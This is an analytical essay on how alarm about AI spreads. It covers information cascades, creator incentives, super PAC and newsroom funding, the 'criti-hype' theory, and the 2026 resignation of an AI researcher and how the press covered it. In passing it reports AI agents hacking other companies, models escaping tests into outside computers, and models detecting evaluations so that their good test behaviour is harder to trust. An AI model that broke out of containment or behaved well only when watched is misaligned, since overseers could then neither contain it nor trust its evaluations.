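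The other pressure is reputational, since someone with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous or foolish. Andrew Sharp, who hosts a technology podcast, gives an example in *Some of All Fears* (2026). After he discussed a viral account of the hack by OpenAI's agents, a listener scolded him for not speaking up for ordinary people who were terrified. Sharp still went on to call AI anxiety rational but the latest public conversation about it "absurd and irresponsible", though a commentator with a smaller audience might have decided to say nothing.

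A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, because the pressures that drive it don't depend on whether the claim is correct. In early March 2020, most people who passed on warnings about COVID-19 knew no epidemiology and were trusting others, and the warnings were right. Calm claims can cascade too. In August 2025, many commentators agreed within weeks that AI progress was stalling, and some of them were probably relying on each other more than on test results. If a claim about AI spread through a cascade, its popularity is poor evidence for it, but readers still have to check the claim itself.

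### What audiences reward in commentators

Writers and video makers can see what their audiences like within hours. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *YouTube Apparatus*, argues that likes, views and comments speed up the feedback between creators and audiences, and that this explains much of what people call radicalization on YouTube. Munger writes about politics, but the same could easily happen to a writer on AI. Someone who publishes a warning, a tutorial and a list of uncertainties, and gets most of the replies to the warning, will be tempted to write another warning, and may be entirely sincere in doing so. Audiences may also pick out people who held strong views from the start, which would not require any writer to change.

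A clear identity helps because people who follow someone want to know what they will get, but it also makes changing one's mind risky. A newsletter might have 20,000 subscribers, 16,000 of whom came for warnings about extinction. If its writer announces that the risk now looks small and a quarter of those 16,000 leave, the newsletter loses 4,000 subscribers in a week, before most people who would welcome the new view have heard of the newsletter.

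Some changes of mind attract an audience. Geoffrey Hinton became far better known to the general public in 2023, when he left Google and began to warn about the technology he had helped to create, but he was a famous scientist and his conversion was dramatic. After Yoshua Bengio became more hopeful, news outlets kept repeating his gloomier remarks. Such cases suggest that audiences and editors reward a move towards alarm more than a move towards doubt, but there are too few of them to establish this. A proper test would track how many followers AI commentators gained or lost after changing their positions.

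### Memes, job tips and long podcasts

Extreme forecasts don't dominate the biggest video platforms, as they would if they had a large advantage everywhere. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* covers about 25,000 videos about AI posted on TikTok and YouTube in 2026, which together had more than 2 billion views. Language models sorted the videos by whether they embraced or resisted AI, and found a ratio of about 3 to 1 in favor of embracing it. The percentages below are weighted by views.

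| Videos embracing AI | Share | Videos resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Lost jobs | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| Companionship | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Breakthrough science | 1% | Energy and data centers | 6% |

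If the 3 to 1 ratio also holds for views, videos about existential risk got about 2 percent of all views, and videos about scientific breakthroughs got less than 1 percent. Most people on these platforms were watching videos of dancing pandas and advice on finding a job.

Watching a video doesn't mean agreeing with it, though. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the article, people also watch things they dislike. Someone who makes a funny video with AI doesn't necessarily expect AI to save humanity, either. Videos about everyday subjects can also be exaggerated. One TikTok video in the sample warned that bottled water would disappear within a couple of years because of AI, which is at least as exaggerated as most talk of extinction. Free Systems also found that many of the most popular videos about existential risk show Hinton or summarize what famous people in AI think, so someone who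 has watched several of them may have heard the same person's opinion each time.

*Rage against the machine* (Schwarz and Unselt, 2024) also found little alarm on YouTube. Most of the easily accessible AI videos it examined from 2018 were either balanced or presented AI as no threat. Schwarz and Unselt didn't regard this as good news, because even these videos failed to explain the risks properly or discuss what society should do about them.

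Long and detailed work on AI can also attract a large audience. Ethan Mollick, who tests AI products and describes where they fail, has hundreds of thousands of newsletter subscribers. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, one of the best known on the subject, features interviews with AI researchers that often last more than two hours. Long work isn't always careful, as the dispute over Patel's "civilizations" showed, but the success of both suggests that many people want more detail than a headline gives.

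How well such work competes depends on whether one counts people or the time they spend. If 300,000 people spend 15 minutes each on a newsletter, they give it 75,000 hours. A clip that 10 million people watch for 20 seconds gets about 56,000 hours. The clip reaches 33 times as many people, but the newsletter gets more total time. A company that sells advertising by the view will prefer the clip, while a writer who lives on subscriptions can earn a very good income from the newsletter.

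## Who pays for the argument and who gains from it

Arguments that people already want to hear attract clicks and subscriptions. Donors can pay to spread an argument whether or not it has an audience. By 2026, they were funding both sides of the AI debate, in elections and in newsrooms.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so its money is the best documented in the debate.

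The largest AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would spend $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which launched months later to counter it, wants stronger safeguards. The figures below for individuals' contributions come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

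| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz, his business partner | Leading the Future | $25 million | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | February and July 2026 |
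| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | May 2026 |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million | June 2026 |

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PACs, on 12 February. When it announced the second gift on 21 July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither could be used to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction matters less than it seems, because Public First Action can pay for its policy work with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

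Both sides have announced totals that outsiders can't check. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* found $75.5 million in the main committee's filings up to 31 March. In June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million that Anthropic had given by then. Neither Public First Action nor Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, has to name its donors.

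The Brockmans pledged $50 million to the super PAC, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Brockman later told staff that he had no plans to give the second half and called the super PAC "so much of a distraction", as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes his decision to pressure from OpenAI's staff. Meta also has money in reserve, in two dormant committees that *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists as holding $45 million and $20 million.

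Payments to influencers are harder to trace. A super PAC must report what it spends for or against a candidate, but a nonprofit that pays a video maker to praise data centers or warn about extinction generally doesn't have to report the payment to the FEC if the video doesn't mention candidates. Election filings therefore can't show how much either side spends this way. A paid video maker may be sincere, since sponsors look for people who already agree with them, but the payment can make an opinion look more popular than it is. In the tracker, White similarly criticizes Build American AI for "grassroots" organizing that presents the industry's agenda as having broad public support.

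### What the money bought

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic congressional primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, was running. By White's figures, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Bores and Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reached almost the same total from FEC records. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

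Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into victories.

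Super PACs can make their records look better by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Election results can't show all the effects of the money, however. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores may abandon a bill on AI, and nobody outside the office would know.

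### Paying for AI reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *Time*, *The Guardian* and NBC News, and pays their salaries. It also funds individual stories. In October 2026, it pledged $10 million for larger grants to newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to Tani (2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Roush (2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*) says these grants can pay for whole new reporting teams. The first was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American broadcaster NPR, according to Abu-Fadel (2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

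Tarbell's own money comes mostly from people worried about AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, lists $26 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 89 percent of it. Coefficient is a major backer of alignment research and gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another 8 percent came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic.

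Critics say these donors are buying coverage of their favourite subject. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, named after the average grant for a story, calls the programme an "influence operation" and says Moskovitz is a major shareholder in Anthropic.

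Under Tarbell's rules, donors have no say in what reporters write, a panel of judges scores grant applications, Tarbell's staff don't see stories before publication, and each funded story carries a disclosure. When Tarbell's fellow at NBC News covered accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC told readers that the institute helps fund Tarbell.

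These rules don't address Dossier's best point, that whoever chooses which proposals to fund influences coverage before anyone writes a word. Tarbell's staff make the final choice when the judges disagree. If a newspaper has the staff for ten investigations and a donor pays for an eleventh, about AI, its readers will see more about AI even if every sentence is fair.

The *Washington Examiner*'s review doesn't show that the stories are slanted, because the newspaper didn't compare them with articles by other AI reporters. Many of the topics it listed, such as deepfakes, cheating, bias and data centers' energy use, are also the main concerns of people who think extinction gets too much attention. In what was roughly an ordinary week for an AI reporter, the fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported on a Chinese company that said AI had made its research more efficient and, a few days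 later, on a study of chatbots that flatter their users.

There is a little evidence that funded reporters are more careful than others. In a review reproduced on Manifund, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wrote that Tarbell's journalists had read the papers they asked about and made far fewer factual errors than other reporters he had dealt with. But he was recommending a donation to Tarbell, and he shares its funders' concerns. A fair test would compare stories that narrowly won a grant with stories that narrowly missed one but were published anyway. Reviewers who didn't know which stories had been funded could check each for errors and missing test conditions.

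AI companies also fund journalism. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculates that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, nearly as much as Tarbell has received from all its donors. Tofel doesn't think newsrooms should refuse corporate money, but he urges caution about OpenAI in particular. If Moskovitz's money makes coverage more alarmist, we should expect OpenAI's to make it less so, but nobody has tested either claim.

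Transformer, which compiled some of the election figures above, is a Tarbell project, and its *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder. White sharply criticizes AI companies' political spending and describes Public First as a group that "claims" to want stronger regulation. Their sympathies differ, but their trackers list the same main donors and nearly the same amounts because both use FEC filings.

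### Is doom a sales pitch?

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that warns about a technology while accepting and spreading inflated claims about it. For example, a professor who warns that an app controls its users' minds has accepted the app maker's boast to advertisers. Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists, who may be sincere.

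The word has since become an accusation against companies. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines criti-hype as exaggerated self-criticism meant to promote a technology's power, and applies the term to two Anthropic researchers who warned of extinction. Jones also wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out eight days later, contained some evidence of it.

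Cal Newport states the marketing theory most sharply in "Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop", a 2026 essay in *The New York Times* that edroso quotes in *The EmpAIre Strikes Back*. If the companies believed their warnings, Newport argues, the only ethical response would be to stop work immediately. They haven't stopped, so they may be warning for other reasons, such as making their technology look powerful before selling shares to the public, or attracting engineers from a culture full of talk of doom.

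A company's leaders can believe that AI is dangerous and that somebody will build it anyway, and conclude that they should build it first. Amodei has argued along these lines, with authoritarian countries as the rivals. The conclusion is very convenient for someone who runs an AI company, and it may be wrong, but he need not be lying about the danger to reach it.

The marketing theory fits some of what companies say. In its July announcement, Anthropic argued for regulation partly by reporting that one of its models had found "thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities", which is both a warning about the model and an advertisement for it. Regulation can also help large companies. If mandatory tests cost $10 million, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $50 million. Anthropic answers that transparency rules should apply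 only to developers of the most powerful models. This would protect small start-ups, but not a company about to catch up with the leaders.

But the theory can't explain where the warnings came from. Bill Joy published his in 2000 and Stephen Hawking gave his in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began warning the public, and Yoshua Bengio is an academic. Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book and run a nonprofit that depends on donors, so they have a stake too, but they want the companies to stop. And Anthropic has asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, including its own, which is an odd request if it only wants publicity.

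The warnings haven't made AI popular either. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers and AI systems that "say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". This doesn't quite refute Newport, since he has investors and engineers in mind, and they may be impressed by a product that frightens everyone else. The theory is probably right about how some companies phrase and time their warnings, but it doesn't explain well why so many people believe them.

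### Optimists own shares too

Optimists about AI have interests at least as strong. Andreessen and Horowitz run a firm that invests in AI companies, and they gave $50 million to a group that opposes strict regulation. Jensen Huang, who calls talk of extinction irresponsible, runs a company that sells AI chips. They gain directly if customers believe AI is valuable and lawmakers believe it is safe, whereas a company that warns of extinction has to hope that investors take the warning as a sign of AI's power rather than its danger.

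Some optimists also have no obvious stake, and some optimism is much older than the companies that optimists now run or fund. Kurzweil was predicting near immortality in the 1990s. The Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening would be just as sound if Andreessen had funded the journalists who reported it. The evidence for and against the marketing theory is therefore similar for optimism and for fear, and anyone who dismisses Amodei's fears because of his financial interest should also discount Andreessen's reassurance.

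A statement is weaker evidence if the speaker would have made it even if it were false. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning is no evidence of danger. If a retired scientist is three times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing it should raise a listener's estimate from 10 percent to 25 percent (odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9). A warning that costs the speaker money, like that of Jacob Coxon, who forfeited equity in Anthropic, is stronger evidence that the speaker is sincere. The speaker's interest doesn't change the size of the danger in any of these cases.

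### Two surprises in November 2026

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A year earlier, Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future.

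A shared limit would hurt the leading companies most, because their rivals could catch up while they waited. It would therefore be strange for OpenAI to want one if it cared only about its lead. A cynic could reply that OpenAI gives up nothing until everyone agrees to the proposal, and that a company that expects limits would rather help write them. The proposal is consistent with both explanations. OpenAI's actions when a limit would delay one of its own products will be much better evidence of its motives.

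OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but researchers can check whether perplexity is easy to game regardless of who raised the objection.

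On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center had organized the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed. Its new statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* describes signatories ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists. People who warn of extinction would hardly have attacked the company most associated with those warnings just before its IPO if the warnings were a joint effort to sell AI shares.

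The two groups could sign for different reasons. An accelerationist may want to weaken a company that lobbies for regulation, while a safety researcher may think the company is building what the regulation should prevent. Neither motive determines whether the accusation is fair. That depends partly on public facts, such as what Anthropic had promised about pausing before it dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026.

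## A case from September 2026: the resignation seen by more than 100 million

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was probably the most widely seen warning about AI so far. Insiders had issued a more careful one six weeks earlier.

### The letter in July

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", but that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which created "a real risk" that AI would advance too fast for people to understand or control. More than 1,100 people signed at first, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by early August. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A week before the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety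 slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents also hacked at least one other company.

The employees asked the US government to back international work on the tools that companies and governments would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Fortune (2026) described the wording as "notably careful and slightly vague". Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees wanted a way to coordinate later and were not asking anyone to slow down now. Some later coverage lost this distinction. Williamson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* that the employees wanted an effort to "deliberately pace the frontier", and did not mention developing tools.

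### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, he announced on X that he had resigned that day. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the first of seven posts, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

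Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed replies that two of his colleagues posted the same evening. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads a research team there, wrote that AI could cause extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

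These claims differ. Coxon gave a deadline without a probability, Hubinger gave a probability for the period up to 2036, and Marks included outcomes other than extinction. If Hubinger's 10 percent risk were spread evenly over the ten years, it would be about 4 percent by the end of 2030, though he may well not think it is spread evenly.

Several headlines and summaries mixed up the claims. Williamson's headline puts "Could Kill Us All Within a Decade" in quotation marks, which combines Coxon's words with Hubinger's deadline. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, also attributed the later date to Coxon and wrongly called him a safety researcher. The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) turned a possibility into a forecast by reporting that he had warned that the AI race "is accelerating towards human extinction".

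### What evidence they offered

Coxon claimed both that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone and that it really could. The replies are good evidence for the first claim, at least at Anthropic. They don't show what everyone in the industry thinks, especially since Anthropic attracts people who worry about this. Someone can also agree that AI "could" kill everyone while thinking it unlikely. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey, for example, gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5 percent chance.

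His posts offered almost no new support for the second claim. He cited rapid AI progress in hacking and other fields, and incidents that the companies had already made public. In *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he told CBS News that AI development "doesn't look that different from" *Terminator*. This vivid comparison isn't evidence for the claim.

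He was more specific in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*. He said that AI models now routinely detect when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests harder to trust. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals, but he worried about what it would do later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Admitting that he had not seen this happen makes his account more believable, but it also makes "neither company is acting responsibly" sound more like a judgment about the whole race than a report of misconduct.

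In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon offered no documents, named no dangerous project and didn't say what anyone should do. The first two complaints are fair. The third is only partly right, because Coxon did suggest a remedy. In *'A gamble with our lives'*, Hajdari (2026) reported that Coxon thought agreements between American companies had become "more viable" and that the world might eventually need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

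### What politicians and executives did

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg also lists Senator Bernie Sanders's plans for a pause among the reactions, but Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon posted. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and pause other advanced development until a new regulator set safety rules.

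Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He and Coxon agreed about the danger but not about what to do. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programmer's blog, compares what the two men wanted. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban, while Amodei had written on 12 September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

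On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Coxon was conciliatory, saying on Fox News that Trump could be "a great person to make a deal" with China. Trump's tone changed that autumn. He launched an AI task force on 4 October (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026) and said in early November, "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

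OpenAI disclosed more hacks in September, voters were angry about data centers, and midterm elections were approaching, so crediting Coxon with this change would be a mistake. The president's language also changed much more than the policy did.

### How many people saw it

Harding reported in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* that the first post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning. Forlini reported more than 150 million on Thursday afternoon, and paddo reported 169 million on Sunday. About half of Sunday's total therefore came in the first night, before most of the television interviews and newspaper articles. The press can't have caused that half, though *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread.

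X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and one person can account for several views. If the average viewer saw the post three times, 169 million views would mean about 56 million people. By paddo's figures, the post got one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030. Huamani (2026) treated views as people in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, writing that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight".

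Safety researchers had resigned from AI companies before. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 6.1 million | about 1 million in 48 hours | over 150 million in 48 hours |
| Best-known words | safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "the world is in peril" | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" |
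| Senior colleagues agreed in public | No | No | Yes |
| AI agents' break-outs in the news | No | No | Yes |
| Public opposition to data centers | Hardly any | Just becoming a majority | Clear majority |

The view counts for Leike and Sharma and the row on data centers come from Lichtenberg. The row on colleagues relies on paddo, who says people inside the companies met earlier resignations with silence. Over the same two days, Coxon got about 150 times as many views as Sharma.

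### Why this warning and not the others

paddo thinks the replies made the difference. One employee's resignation is easy to dismiss, but it is harder to dismiss when the person in charge of alignment agrees and gives a number. This is plausible, and it would explain why Leike, who was far more senior than Coxon, drew a much smaller audience. But Hubinger replied on the same evening, so the daily totals can't show what the post would have done without him. X could check by comparing views per hour before and after Hubinger's reply, and by counting how many people first saw Coxon's post through it.

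Forlini gives more weight to the summer's containment failures. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had got out of tests and into other organizations' computers, so readers now had real examples of AI systems doing things their makers didn't want. In the days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's leaders had also been warning about the speed of progress.

Lichtenberg also points to public anger about data centers, which may have made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. The earlier cases fit this explanation less well, because Sharma got fewer views in February 2026 than Leike did in May 2024, when data centers were much less of an issue. But Sharma's count covers only two days, and the public was only starting to turn against data centers then.

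Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can explain how a small early lead becomes a huge one, but not why this post had the lead. Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, prefers "preference cascade", in which people reveal a belief they already held because others have started to do so. That fits Anthropic's staff, who presumably didn't learn of the danger from Coxon's thread. Either kind of cascade is possible among the millions who shared it, and the view count doesn't show which one happened.

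Lichtenberg and paddo both treat the three warnings as much the same, but Coxon's may have spread further simply because it was blunter. In the words people remember, Leike complained about a company's priorities and Sharma didn't say what the peril was, while Coxon said that AI could kill everyone, and by when. A blunter warning might have spread just as far in 2024.

One case isn't enough to separate these explanations, because the three resignations in the table differ in at least four ways that could matter, and X itself had changed too. A better comparison would be another resignation in the same month, worded just as bluntly, that nobody senior endorsed.

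### The case against the press

Karl Bode, a technology writer, made the angriest criticism. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), he accuses reporters of falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He says Coxon's main concern was that software had "gone sentient". Nothing in the posts that newspapers quoted is about sentience, and Coxon predicted that these "will soon be superhuman systems". Bode also mocks the idea that software had "slipped its leash", though both companies had announced that something very like this had happened.

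Bode's other claims are partly right. "Zero evidence" is close to fair for extinction itself, but not for what Coxon's colleagues believed. Bode is right that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, but Coxon had been at OpenAI before that. Bode also says Coxon had made "a small fortune", but gives no figure. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so Bode could be right about the money Coxon made there. Coxon said on Fox that global warming "doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Bode calls this climate change denialism, but a person can say that and still accept that the planet is warming.

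Bode also wrote on 24 September that "nothing changed" and that nobody was slowing down. No major law had passed, though two weeks is very little time to pass one. But OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models four days earlier, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Bode may not have known about the pause, which followed a new incident with a research model, not Coxon's thread.

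The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis thinks reporters covered the wrong story and should examine the beliefs of AI executives, such as transhumanism and longtermism. He complains that reporters treat company heads as experts although many "left college early". Downes (2026), in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, says the article is overstated and crude, "but it's not wrong". The remark about college is true of Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, but Amodei and Demis Hassabis have doctorates. The remark also matters little here, since neither Coxon nor Hubinger runs a company. Executives' beliefs are a good subject for reporters, but readers can't learn from them whether the danger is real.

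*L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026), published by the French media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, called the coverage a journalistic failure and a panic that delighted the industry. Prévost was right to put "whistleblower" in quotation marks, since Coxon had revealed no private information about either company, according to Ian Krietzberg of Puck News. Axios still used the word in a headline. Prévost's claim about the industry is too broad. Some companies may gain from looking powerful, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia has publicly attacked such warnings, and no AI company would be delighted by a bill that threatened its researchers with prison.

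Linehan (2026) complains more mildly, in the *Irish Times* column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". This is true, though reporters aren't entirely to blame, because nobody can answer the main question. They could still have told readers which parts of the story could be checked.

The best defence of the press is that a sincere warning from insiders is news. Axios argued that ignoring people who see unreleased models would be reckless. Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," though he still has a stake in the industry through his OpenAI equity. Hubinger's reply was newsworthy even for readers who think extinction is impossible. Anthropic was weeks from an IPO that could value it at $2 trillion, and the person in charge of a central safety problem had said the company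 had no plan to solve it.

### What the articles contained

Six articles from the first few days, though not a random sample, show how uneven the reporting was. One of them, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), is mostly about the odds of extinction.

| Article | Noted the lack of evidence | Included critics | Explained the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, on the insiders' warnings | Yes | Unnamed | No |
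| Axios, on the extinction debate | No | Unnamed | Yes |
| Huamani | No | No | Gave none |
| Hajdari | No | No | Gave none |
| Williamson | No | No | No |
| Forlini | Yes | Two, named | No |

None of the six articles quoted a named person who thinks extinction is unlikely. Even the two critics Forlini quoted, Krietzberg and the journalist Taylor Lorenz, objected to Coxon's vagueness, not his forecast. People who disagreed with the forecast were easy to find. The security writer Nathan Hamiel called the claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) and recommended a rebuttal by the AI researcher Gary Marcus. The six articles reported that some people suspected a marketing stunt, but didn't explain why an informed person might expect humanity to survive.

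Axios handled the lack of evidence well in its first report. It told readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" and that nobody was saying current AI was an imminent threat. Huamani asked Coxon and both companies for comment and got no immediate answer, which is about as much checking as a reporter can do in a day.

The coverage was less careful with Hubinger's number. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that it was a personal estimate, but changed "not clearly on track" to "not on a path to finding one", which is more pessimistic. Axios' article on the extinction debate explained that 10 percent can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing gave its next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. This explanation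 helps, but it may make Hubinger sound less serious than he was, since he wrote "more than" 10 percent and said he earnestly believed it. The article also lists Amodei's 25 percent alongside Hubinger's figure, although Amodei was talking about things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, suggests a more systematic way to question such a number. Analysts often calculate a risk by multiplying the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability. For a flood, these are the chance of high water, the value of the houses in its way, and the share of that value the water would destroy. In Hubinger's case, the exposure is everyone alive. But "AI" is a very vague hazard, and a single figure doesn't show how much of the danger comes from the chance that someone builds a hostile superintelligence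 and how much from people's inability to stop it. Benthall also asks what Marks could have meant by outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. A reporter could have put both questions to the two researchers, who were answering people on X that week.
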